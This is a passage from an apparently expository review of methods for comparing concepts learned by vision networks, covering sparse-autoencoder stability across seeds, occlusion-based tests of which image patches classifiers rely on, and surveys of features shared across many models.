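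For any one concept, a lower share for DINOv2 means only that the concept is active more often in that network. The measure counts only patches on which all three networks agree, so the count is the same for each network. It therefore can't show whether SigLIP and ViT have more in common with each other, although the paper takes DINOv2's lower figure as a sign that they do.

The training method itself favours shared concepts. A concept that helps to reconstruct all three networks lowers the total error more than a concept that helps with only one, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. The 1,000 or so evenly shared concepts therefore show that much common information exists, but they can't tell us what fraction of each network's concepts is shared. (RDX has the opposite bias, since it discards whatever the networks have in common.)

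For comparison, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each network separately and looked for matching concept vectors, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 38% of the universal concepts had a match for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The researchers suggest that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. Some of the mismatch may instead arise because sparse autoencoders can find different concepts in the same network from one run to the next.

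Despite the bias, a few concepts were active almost only in one network. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted views and the corners of box-shaped objects. One specific to SigLIP responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", which makes sense for a network trained on images and text. Like the differences between DINO and DINOv2, these concepts seem to reflect the networks' training more than their architecture.

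Thasarathan and colleagues also report that more important concepts tend to be more widely shared. They measure importance by how much a concept contributes to reconstructing the activations, not by how much it contributes to a class score. The correlation between importance and the number of patches on which a concept was active in all three networks was 0.63 for all concepts and 0.89 for those with more than 1,000 such patches. Part of this correlation probably results from how the two quantities are defined. A concept that is active on many patches will tend to have a high average strength, which increases its importance, and it is also more likely to be active in all three networks at once.

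The study did not test whether the networks rely on these concepts to classify images. As designed, it could not have tested whether all three rely on the same concept for a given class, because only ViT was trained to classify the ImageNet photographs. A concept such as "auditorium" could be active in all three networks without contributing to any particular class score. A test would require three scene classifiers. Removing the concept from each classifier's activations would show whether the scores for auditorium-like classes fall in all three.

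## Telling architectural differences from run-to-run variation

A ResNet and a vision transformer may use different concepts because of their design, or only because they came from different training runs. Retraining the same architecture with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, gives a different network. Repeating the concept extraction with a new seed can also give different concepts from the same network. A difference between architectures has to be larger than the differences caused by retraining and by repeating the extraction.

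### Training the same architecture again

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 with different seeds on bird photographs. They used RSVC, which predicts each concept in one network from the other's activations, to compare the copies and found highly similar concepts. They then kept the architecture, changed the training, and compared each new network with the first copy.

| Change in training | Dissimilar concepts |
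|---|---|
| new seed only | few |
| 169 classes of waterbirds left out | slightly more |
| photographs of cars added | many more |
| training on ImageNet first, then on birds | the most |

So training can change a network's concepts a great deal without any change in architecture. This adds to the doubt about the earlier comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-S, because the two models were trained on different images and, judging by their file names, with different recipes.

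The first copy of ResNet-18 labelled only 34% of the test photographs correctly, so the close match between seeds may not hold for better-trained networks. A second test used DINO and MAE, two differently pretrained transformers that were about twice as accurate on birds. The average similarity between DINO and MAE was still 0.80 when Kondapaneni and colleagues repeated the final training on birds with a new seed, while two copies of DINO with different seeds scored 0.89.

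The score of 0.80 looks less like a large difference given that two copies of the same network reach only 0.89. That benchmark is probably too high for networks trained from scratch, because both copies of DINO started from the same pretrained weights and the seed affected only the last stage.

The closest evidence for scene networks is the earlier test on five separately trained AlexNets, in which units that matched the same concepts often mattered most to the same class. That suggests some consistency between seeds, but we can't infer from it how much two explanations of "shoe shop" from different seeds would overlap.

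### Extracting concepts from the same network again

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much the extracted concepts change when the network stays the same. They trained each sparse autoencoder four times on the same activations, changing only the seed. To compare two runs, they paired the concept vectors one to one to maximise the average cosine, and called that average the stability. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) is the older family of methods that includes RSVC's extraction method.

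| Extraction method | Stability | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| standard sparse autoencoder | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest concepts for each activation. Fel and colleagues interpret its average score of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that retraining with a new seed keeps half the concepts and replaces the rest. The same average could also mean that every concept shifts partway, with a cosine of about 0.5 to its nearest equivalent. If half the concepts survive unchanged, researchers can keep those and discard the rest, but if all of them shift, there are no stable concepts to keep.

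The threshold for counting two concepts as a match also matters. In one example, the best match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" concept scored only 0.58, and Fel and colleagues treat the concept as having no counterpart. Thasarathan and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a match.

The older factorisation methods gave much more stable concepts but explained less of the activations. RSVC's concepts may therefore vary less between runs than those from sparse autoencoder methods, although RSVC extracts ten concepts per class rather than 2,000 for the whole network.

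### Does the archetypal fix work?

Fel and colleagues proposed to stabilise sparse autoencoders by restricting where a concept vector can lie. An ordinary autoencoder can put it anywhere in activation space. An archetypal one must build it as a weighted average of real activations,

**d** = *w*₁**c**₁ + *w*₂**c**₂ + … + *w*ₘ**c**ₘ,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Because there are far too many activations to use them all, the **c** vectors are the centres of 32,000 clusters found by the k-means algorithm. The relaxed version in the table also lets each vector move a short distance away from this average. It seems to combine the stability of the older methods with the accuracy of the newer ones.

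Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this stability comes from the starting point. Every archetypal run begins with the same cluster centres as its concept vectors, so two runs agree perfectly before training starts, whereas each run of an ordinary autoencoder begins with different random vectors. The high score may therefore show only that training didn't move the runs far apart.

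They tested this on DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits. They used the same kind of pairing but reported distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine.

| Method | Starting vectors | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary TopK autoencoder | random | 0.433 |
| archetypal autoencoder | shared cluster centres | 0.243 |
| ordinary TopK autoencoder | shared cluster centres | 0.068 |

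The ordinary autoencoder, which has no archetypal restriction, became the most stable of the three when it was given the shared start. It also reconstructed the activations slightly better than the archetypal one. This is strong evidence that a shared start is enough to produce high stability, at least in this setting.

A test of whether the restriction helps runs converge has to start them apart. Brzozowski and Chung ran such a test on a small language model. Ordinary runs ended at a distance of about 0.17, while archetypal runs with random starts fell from 0.88 to only about 0.35, so the restriction apparently slowed convergence. They did not repeat the test on a vision network, and their vision experiment covers one image class and one group of settings, so the restriction could still help elsewhere.

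Brzozowski and Chung also found a possible fault in the measure. If all activations lie on one side of the origin, vectors built from them point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated concepts seem similar. The average cosine between DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.298, but it dropped to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. *Archetypal SAE* describes a preprocessing step that would remove this offset, but they did not find the step in the public code. A baseline cosine of 0.3 is too low to explain a stability of 0.93 on its own, so the shared start is the more serious objection.

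A shared starting point still makes an extraction repeatable, as does a fixed seed, and this is useful in practice. But repeatability doesn't show that the resulting concepts are better than those another starting point would have given. Two networks have different activation spaces, so in a comparison each would get its own repeatable but partly arbitrary list of concepts, and some of the difference between the lists could come from those arbitrary choices.

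### Fitting each activation separately

A more recent proposal keeps the random starts and changes the fitting. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder is to blame. It has to estimate the strength of every concept with one quick formula, and training then adjusts the concept vectors to suit these rough estimates. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation **a**, it searches for the non-negative strengths **u** that minimise

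½‖**a** − **uW**‖² + λ(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ),

where the rows of **W** are the concept vectors (a constant offset is left out here). The second term pushes most strengths to zero. Because it also makes the remaining ones too small, ConSDL then refits those without the penalty. Finally it updates the concept vectors, with a further penalty on near-identical concepts that are active together.

Choi and colleagues trained every method with three seeds, varying both the starting vectors and the order of the data, so the objection to the archetypal method doesn't apply. These are the results for CLIP with 12,288 concepts. The last column shows how well the strengths of paired concepts correlate across images.

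| Method | Average cosine of paired concepts | Correlation of their strengths |
|---|---|---|
| standard sparse autoencoder | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| MP-SAE, which selects concepts one at a time | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

Nearly three quarters of ConSDL's concepts (about 9,000) clearly persisted when the seed changed, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other two runs. Roughly a third of the standard autoencoder's concepts (about 4,000) met the same threshold.

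ConSDL's advantage is smaller on average across two vision and two language models. Its cosine was only 1.9% higher than the best competitor's, although its strengths were 13.3% more consistent. Choi and colleagues left the archetypal autoencoder out of the comparison because they couldn't find settings that gave stable results. Training ConSDL on CLIP at this size also takes over ten times as long as training a standard autoencoder.

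A stability score can mislead because runs agree more easily when many of the concepts are near-duplicates. In one of their checks, removing the penalty on near-identical concepts raised the cosine for CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but about 5,600 of the 12,288 concepts were then near-duplicates of others.

CLIP and DINOv2 are general-purpose vision models, not scene classifiers. Anyone comparing scene networks would have to measure how stable their own extraction method is on those networks, since stability varies with the setting. For example, the standard autoencoder was more stable than TopK in Fel and colleagues' test on DINOv2 but slightly less stable in this one.

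### Why different concepts can fit equally well

Better fitting helps only up to a point if several sets of concepts describe the same activations equally well. Suppose a network represents the direction in which a shoe points as a position on a circle. One extraction run finds four concepts, for shoes that point right, up, left and down. Another run finds the four diagonals. Either set can reproduce every point on the circle exactly with at most two active concepts. But each concept's best match in the other set has a cosine similarity of only cos 45° ≈ 0.71, although both sets describe the same circle.

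Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this explains some of the instability. A manifold, in their sense, is a curved structure with few dimensions, such as this circle. They found manifolds for colours, temperatures and days of the week in a language model. A sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold with a small group of concepts that are active together everywhere on it, or with many concepts that each cover a small region. In practice they found an untidy mixture of the two. Their evidence comes from a language model and synthetic data, so we don't know how much of the instability in image classifiers has this cause.

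Even with a fixed set of concept vectors, the same activation can be described in more than one way. If the set contains all eight shoe directions, the activation for a shoe pointing 20° above "right" is both 0.94 × right + 0.34 × up and 0.42 × down-right + 0.91 × up-right. Both descriptions are exact and use two concepts, but they have no concepts in common.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen more generally. For some sets of concept vectors, any encoder has an equally accurate rival that picks different concepts for some inputs. They also show when the answer becomes nearly unique. The reconstruction must be accurate, the data must sample the activation space densely, and concepts must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In addition, the concepts involved in any two observed activations must be distinct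 enough that

(1 − δ)‖**u**‖² ≤ ‖**uW**‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖**u**‖²

for every set of strengths **u**, positive or negative, on those concepts, with a small δ. The eight shoe directions fail this condition. Subtracting the second description of the shoe from the first gives the strengths 0.94, 0.34, −0.42 and −0.91, for which ‖**u**‖² is 2, but the vectors cancel out and ‖**uW**‖² is 0.

Nelson and colleagues built an autoencoder that encourages the condition. In Choi and colleagues' test on CLIP, it raised the average cosine similarity from 0.558 for TopK to 0.683, but the result was still far from unique.

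Equally good alternatives don't explain all the instability, because an autoencoder can also fail to find the right concepts. Choi and colleagues also made synthetic activations from a known set of random concept vectors, without any curved structures. With 3,072 true concepts that were all equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered them with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288, its average was only 0.18, while ConSDL's recovery stayed nearly perfect.

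Better fitting would help if runs differ because they failed to recover the concepts, but if they found equivalent alternatives, it would make more sense to compare groups of concepts. In the shoe example, no concept from one run closely matches a concept from the other, but both groups span the same plane.

### A design that isolates architecture

To attribute a difference to architecture, researchers would have to train several copies of each architecture on the same photographs, with the same training recipe and to a similar accuracy. They would then extract concepts from every copy using the same probe images and method. RSVC used slightly different factorisations for ResNets and transformers, but semi-NMF, which allows negative activations, could be used for both.

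Similar accuracy matters because a more accurate network may have learnt concepts that a less accurate one of the same design would also learn with more training. Similar accuracy is fairly easy to achieve on Places365, where AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet are about equally accurate.

The training recipe is harder to control for. A recipe developed for ResNets may suit transformers badly, but if each architecture gets its own recipe, a difference between the models could come from either the architecture or the recipe. One solution is to train both architectures with both recipes and keep only the differences between architectures that appear under both. This still wouldn't show which part of the design was responsible, because architectures differ in several ways at once, including their normalisation layers.

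Suppose a study trains three ResNets and three transformers in this way, and lists the five most important concepts for "shoe shop" in each. (The lists are invented.)

| Network | Top five concepts |
|---|---|
| ResNet, seed 1 | shoe, shelf, price tag, boot, counter |
| ResNet, seed 2 | shoe, shelf, price tag, boot, mirror |
| ResNet, seed 3 | shoe, shelf, price tag, boot, bench |
| transformer, seed 1 | shoe, shelf, price tag, glass, lamp |
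| transformer, seed 2 | shoe, shelf, price tag, glass, poster |
| transformer, seed 3 | shoe, shelf, price tag, glass, carpet |

The overlap of two lists is the number of concepts they share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. Any two ResNets share four concepts out of six, an overlap of 0.67, and so do any two transformers. A ResNet and a transformer share three out of seven, or 0.43. An architectural effect requires lower overlap between architectures than within them, as is the case here. If two ResNets also overlapped by only 0.43, the same overlap between a ResNet and a transformer would not be evidence of an architectural difference.

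A study that compared only the first copy of each model would have found four differences: "boot" and "counter" in the ResNet, and "glass" and "lamp" in the transformer. Only "boot" and "glass" depend on the architecture, while "counter" and "lamp" change with the seed. VGG16's "price tag" in Zhou and colleagues' comparison could be due to either the architecture or the seed.

A permutation test measures how often a gap this large would appear if the architecture labels were arbitrary. It splits the six networks into two groups of three in all 10 possible ways and computes the gap between the average overlap within groups and the average overlap between them. The split by architecture gives a gap of 0.24, and each of the other nine gives −0.03. One split in 10 reaches 0.24, so the p-value is 0.1, which is the lowest possible with three seeds per architecture, however large the effect. With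 four seeds each, there would be 35 splits, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/35, or about 0.03.

The same limit applies to the comparison of DINO with MAE, which used two copies of each. Four networks can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so even a perfect separation would have a p-value of 0.33.

If all 365 scene classes are tested separately with four seeds per architecture, about 10 would reach the lowest possible p-value by chance, and a researcher could pick one of them as a striking example. It would be safer to average the overlap of each pair of networks over all the classes and then run a single test.

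The concept extraction also needs several runs on every network, with the overlaps averaged over those runs. The extra runs make each network's overlaps more precise, but 10 extractions from each of six networks still leave only 10 ways to split the networks into two groups of three.

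## Testing reliance by hiding parts of the image

Shoes and price tags usually appear together in shoe shops, so a direction in a network's activations that tracks one will often track the other. This correlation can't show which of them the network uses. To find out, researchers can hide only the price tags. If the class score falls, the network probably relied on something in the hidden region. This test alters the photograph, whereas unit removal and the replacement test alter a network's internal activations. Researchers can therefore hide the same pixels from a ResNet and a transformer without first matching their concepts.

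Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used this approach to compare 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, mostly of objects. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.)

### The smallest sets of patches that suffice

Jiang and colleagues divide each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. They keep a few patches sharp, replace the rest with a heavily blurred version of the photograph, and record the network's confidence. The network converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its confidence in a class is the probability for that class.

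A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of patches *N* for which

confidence(*N*) ≥ 0.9 × confidence(full photograph),

and which falls below that level if any patches are taken away. One photograph can have several such sets. Checking every combination of 49 patches would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ tests, so the search extends only the five most promising combinations at each step (a beam search). It can miss some sets.

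The idea comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which applied it to a VGG network. The number of explanations for a photograph depends on how much they may overlap. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) found more than one explanation for about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs when two explanations could share at most one patch. So a single network can recognise many photographs in more than one way.

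### Adding up evidence or accepting alternatives

Jiang and colleagues also test networks on only part of a sufficient set. They remove one patch at a time and count the smaller sets, called sub-explanations, that keep at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of the full-image confidence.

Suppose network A needs four patches to recognise a shoe shop, showing shoes, a price tag, a counter and a shelf. Any three patches keep 75% of its confidence, any two keep 55% and any one keeps 30%. At the 50% threshold, A has one minimal sufficient explanation and ten sub-explanations, four with three patches and six with two. Network B is confident when shown the shoes with the price tag, or the counter with the shelf, but a single patch keeps only 20% of its confidence. B has two minimal sufficient explanations and no sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues call A's behaviour compositional and B's disjunctive.

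These are the averages per photograph for six of the networks. VGG19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG16, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers. Swin-T and DeiT-S are vision transformers. The distilled DeiT-S also learned from the outputs of a convolutional network.

| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations (80%) | Sub-explanations (50%) |
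|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |

ConvNeXt-T and the two ordinary transformers have far more sub-explanations at the 50% threshold than the other models, which suggests they lose confidence gradually as patches disappear. The distilled DeiT-S fits the disjunctive pattern of many small sufficient sets and few sub-explanations well, but VGG19 and ResNet50 fit it less well because they have fewer sufficient sets than Swin-T, and their sets are only slightly smaller.

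The difference is much larger than the variation between training runs. Over three seeds, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 488, while a ResNet50 with a modern training recipe averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 68. Few of the comparisons discussed so far check for variation between training runs.

The averages still exaggerate how much two networks differ on a typical photograph. A set of 8 patches has only 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so nine such sets would give at most about 2,300 sub-explanations. Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come partly from photographs with much larger sets (a set of 12 has 4,094 subsets), unless the count includes the same subset several times. Jiang and colleagues say that the networks use similar features on many photographs, and that any network can show either behaviour on a particular photograph.

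Differences in how confident the networks are could also explain some of the contrast. Suppose a network chooses between "shoe shop" and one other class, and that shoes and a counter each add 4 to the lead of "shoe shop". Its confidence is 0.9997 with both and 0.982 with either alone, so each is sufficient and the network looks disjunctive. If every score is halved, the confidence is 0.982 with both and 0.881 with either alone. That is just under 90% of the full value, so the network now needs both, has two sub-explanations and looks compositional. Yet it still gives every photograph the same label and combines the same evidence in the same proportions. Counting sub-explanations with raw scores instead of confidences would avoid this problem.

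### Normalisation matters more than attention

ConvNeXt-T behaves like the transformers although it is convolutional, so convolution alone can't explain the low counts in the older networks. To look for the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, changing one part of the design at a time.

They first made both networks combine information over smaller areas of the image, which reduced the number of sub-explanations at the 50% threshold by about 40%. They then changed the normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers. Batch normalisation, standard in ResNets, rescales each channel (the output of one filter) separately, using statistics from many photographs. Layer normalisation, usual in transformers, rescales all the channels of one photograph together, and group normalisation does so within groups of channels.

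| Network with smaller areas | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Batch normalisation reduced the count by 78% in both the convolutional network and the transformer, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The rest of each design stayed the same, which is good reason to think that normalisation affects how these networks combine evidence. With layer normalisation, the two networks differ from each other much less than either differs from its own batch-normalised version.

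Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few strong activations can dominate the prediction because batch normalisation doesn't balance channels against one another. The strongest channels in the last block were indeed more dominant in the versions with batch normalisation. But in the AlexNet study described earlier, batch normalisation made a network less dependent on any single unit, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The studies used different networks and measured different things, so both results may be correct.

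Distillation cut DeiT-S's count from 2,408 to 468 without a switch to batch normalisation, so the count depends on training as well as architecture.

### Showing one network what another finds important

Sub-explanation counts describe how a network combines patches, but not whether two networks use the same ones. Jiang and colleagues test this with cross-testing. They use iGOS++ to produce a heatmap of the regions that matter most to one network. Then, starting from a blurred photograph, they reveal the pixels in order of importance and measure a second network's confidence as they do so. The insertion score is the average confidence, rescaled so that the fully blurred photograph scores 0 and the original scores 1. It can exceed 1 if a partly revealed photograph gives higher confidence than the original.

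In this table, each row is the network that sees the revealed photograph, and each column is the network that supplied the heatmap.

| Tested network | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
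| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Every network scores highest with its own heatmap, but most scores with another network's heatmap are above 0.7, so the important regions overlap considerably. When Jiang and colleagues plotted all the networks by similarity, older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers formed rough clusters. Distillation moved the transformers closer to the CNNs.

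The versions with batch normalisation stayed in the same clusters as their original designs. Changing the normalisation therefore seems to affect how a network combines regions much more than which regions it uses.

The scores are also asymmetric. ConvNeXt-T scores 0.82 with VGG19's regions, but VGG19 scores only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues infer that older CNNs use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use. But the same scores could result if VGG19 copes worse with partly blurred photographs, which would lower its score for any heatmap not tailored to it.

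Some of the gap between networks also appears between training runs. Separately trained copies of Swin-T scored 0.87 on average with one another's heatmaps (standard deviation 0.05). Swin-T scored 0.82 with ResNet50's heatmaps, only about one standard deviation lower. The evidence for a difference between architectures is clearer for ResNets. Copies of one modern ResNet50 scored 0.885 with one another's heatmaps (standard deviation 0.01), while three other modern ResNet50s scored only 0.75 to 0.77 with ConvNeXt-T's heatmaps.

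Jiang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a modern ResNet50. The combination was 82.9% accurate, compared with 82.1% for the best single network. This may be because the networks use partly different evidence, but averaging several networks with the same architecture often improves accuracy too, so a fair test would compare the two gains.

### What the network sees in place of a hidden patch

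A typical sufficient set contains seven patches and leaves 86% of the photograph blurred. Such pictures are rare in training data, so a drop in confidence may come from the blur itself rather than the loss of evidence.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that hiding regions with black patches can itself seriously distort a classifier's predictions. ResNet50 gave a partly covered flatworm labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was covered, the model's wrong labels were largely unrelated to the original one. Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process an image as a list of patches and can leave out the hidden ones. A small transformer tested this way usually kept its label or chose a related one.

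Blurring patches of an image disturbs ResNets less than blacking them out, but it also removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what fully blurred photographs showed. If a network can too, the blurred patches still give it evidence.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the count for four networks with plain grey patches instead of blur. At the 50% threshold, Swin-T's sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. These three networks stayed in the same order, but Swin-T went from having 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50 to about six times as many.

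One possible reason is that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T use the blurred surroundings as evidence. Another is that grey patches have sharp edges, which could disturb these two networks more. Jiang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, but Jain and colleagues found that transformers tolerate blacked-out patches better than ResNets do, which is some evidence against it. The grey test did not include the networks with altered normalisation, so it is unknown whether the 78% reduction depends on blur.

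Jain and colleagues also cross-tested the networks, removing patches from each according to its own ranking and those of other networks. The rankings came from LIME, which scores patches by switching them on and off. They blacked out the top-ranked patches for ResNet50 and left them out of the input for a transformer. ResNet50's label changed about equally fast whether the ranking was its own, a second ResNet50's, the transformer's or random. The transformer's label changed fastest with its own ranking, followed by that of a second copy, while ResNet50's ranking had little effect. This doesn't show that the two architectures rely on different regions, because ResNet50's ranking was a poor guide even to ResNet50. After ResNet50 was retrained on photographs with half the patches blacked out, its own ranking did work best, but the retrained network may have a different strategy from the original.

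### Pixels instead of patches

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to both the fixed grid and the confidence threshold. When the full-image confidence is low, a set of patches can keep 90% of it even though another class now scores higher. This can't happen when the full-image confidence is above 0.56, because the original class then keeps more than half of the total probability. It can happen much more easily with sub-explanations at the 50% threshold, so these show how gradually confidence falls but don't establish that the classifier would still choose the same label.

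Kelly and colleagues instead looked for a nearly minimal set of pixels from which a network still gives its original label when all the other pixels are set to a fixed value. They compared 15 networks from five architectures on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the sets covered 5% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and 23% for Inception V4, an older CNN.

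They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Between pairs of architectures, each represented by its best network, the coefficient ranged from 0.14 (EVA Giant and Inception V4) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and a large vision transformer). ConvNeXt overlapped less with ResNet152 (0.16) than with either transformer, so here too the architectures don't divide by whether they use convolution or attention.

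These low values overstate the disagreement. The coefficient can't be high for sets of such different sizes. Even if EVA Giant's 5% lay entirely inside Inception V4's 23%, it would be only about 0.38. Kelly and colleagues also compare only the top-ranked set from each network. Two networks that can both recognise the scene from either the shoes or the counter would have no overlap if the search ranked the shoes first in one and the counter first in the other. Set sizes differed significantly within four of the five architectures.

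Smaller sets of image regions aren't necessarily better explanations. Jiang and colleagues chose a coarse grid because a search over fine detail can find patterns that trigger a label without resembling the object. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar problem in text classifiers, where a set of words can seem sufficient only because of how the method removes the others.

### Removing whole objects

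Patches and pixels are not concepts. A patch can contain half a shoe, part of a shelf and some floor, and two supposedly alternative sets of patches may show the left and right sides of the same shoe. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) replaces the grid with superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. Superpixels follow the edges of objects more closely than patches do, but they don't come with names.

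Another limit is that few of the photographs show places. ImageNet has only a few place classes, such as shoe shops, and 5,000 photographs spread over 1,000 classes give only about five for each. In one example, Jiang and colleagues showed the models only the regions of a bakery photograph that were important to Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T and the ResNets were less confident than Swin-T, while the distilled DeiT-S was more confident. One photograph can't show how these models recognise bakeries in general.

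The 2014 deletion experiment by Zhou and colleagues is closer to the question because it removed outlined objects from scenes. The remaining parts of amusement park images contained a carousel in 75% of cases and a roller coaster in 50%. But the experiment examined only one network. Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet50 with a small transformer, both trained to list the objects in everyday photographs. When they removed the people from 21,634 photographs, ResNet50's list of other objects changed more than the transformer's. ResNet50 may have relied more on people as context, or the black boxes covering them may have affected its output, since only the transformer skipped those patches.

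Image-editing models can now fill the hidden area with plausible background instead. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses one to remove single objects from scenes, then measures how people and vision-language models change their descriptions. The vision-language models write sentences rather than choose from a fixed list of scene classes. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses an editing model to change concepts step by step to alter a classifier's answer, without access to the classifier's internals. Either technique could be used to compare scene networks.

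Such a comparison would have to remove objects together as well as one at a time. The numbers in this invented example are scores for "shoe shop".

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 10 |
| without shoes | 6 | 9 |
| without counter | 6 | 9 |
| without either | 2 | 2 |

Network A adds up the evidence, while B needs only one of the two objects. Removing one object at a time would suggest that B hardly relies on either, although it loses as much as A when both are removed. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes sufficient evidence, which is enough for a label, from necessary evidence, whose removal changes the label. For B, the shoes are almost sufficient but not necessary.

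Experiments with edited photographs also need controls. An editing model might fill an empty shelf with handbags, which would add evidence for another kind of shop, or it might leave traces that affect one network more than another. Removing an irrelevant object of similar size from the same photograph would show how much the editing itself changes each network's score.

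## Surveys of shared features across many vision models

The comparisons described so far involved at most 15 networks. A larger survey is needed to tell whether a concept that two of them share is common to nearly all vision models or just a coincidence of that pair. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined 162 networks, including the four architectures in the shoe shop comparison: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50. However, the survey used versions of these four trained on ImageNet, and its photographs show objects rather than scenes.

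### Scoring how widely a dimension recurs

Mahner and colleagues passed 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through every network and recorded the activations just before the last layer. They then compared the networks by which photographs each one treats as similar, which avoids having to match the activations themselves. The similarity of photographs *i* and *j* in a network is

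*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖**a**ᵢ − **a**ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where **a**ᵢ is the activation for photograph *i* and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical activations give 1 and very different ones give nearly 0.

The next step approximates the full similarity table as **S** ≈ **WW**ᵀ, where **W** has one row per photograph and 50 columns of non-negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, which plays the same role as an extracted concept but is a list of values, one per photograph, instead of a direction in activation space.

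Suppose two networks are compared on four photographs, of a shoe, a boot, an apple and a pear. Each dimension of a network has one entry per photograph, in that order. Network A has the dimensions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying two photographs' entries in each dimension and adding the products gives their similarity, which is 1 for the shoe and boot, 1 for the apple and pear, and 0 for any pairing of footwear with fruit. Network B has the dimensions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The entries refer to the same photographs in both networks, so the dimensions can be compared across them. The squared cosine is 1 between the two footwear dimensions and 0.5 between the two fruit dimensions.

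For every pair of networks, Mahner and colleagues match the 50 dimensions one to one so that the total squared cosine between matched dimensions is as high as possible. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks. Because the dimensions are lists of non-negative numbers, they overlap somewhat even when they are unrelated, so the researchers shuffle the photographs in one network to measure chance agreement and correct for it. A corrected score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means a perfect match in every other network.

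The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54, with a median of 0.22, so a typical dimension recurs only weakly. Repeated runs on the same network agreed at a median of only 0.84, which makes 0.84 a more realistic ceiling than 1. The highest-scoring dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. The repeated runs apparently redid the factorisation without retraining the networks from new seeds, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall retraining alone would cause.

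### What the most shared dimensions contain

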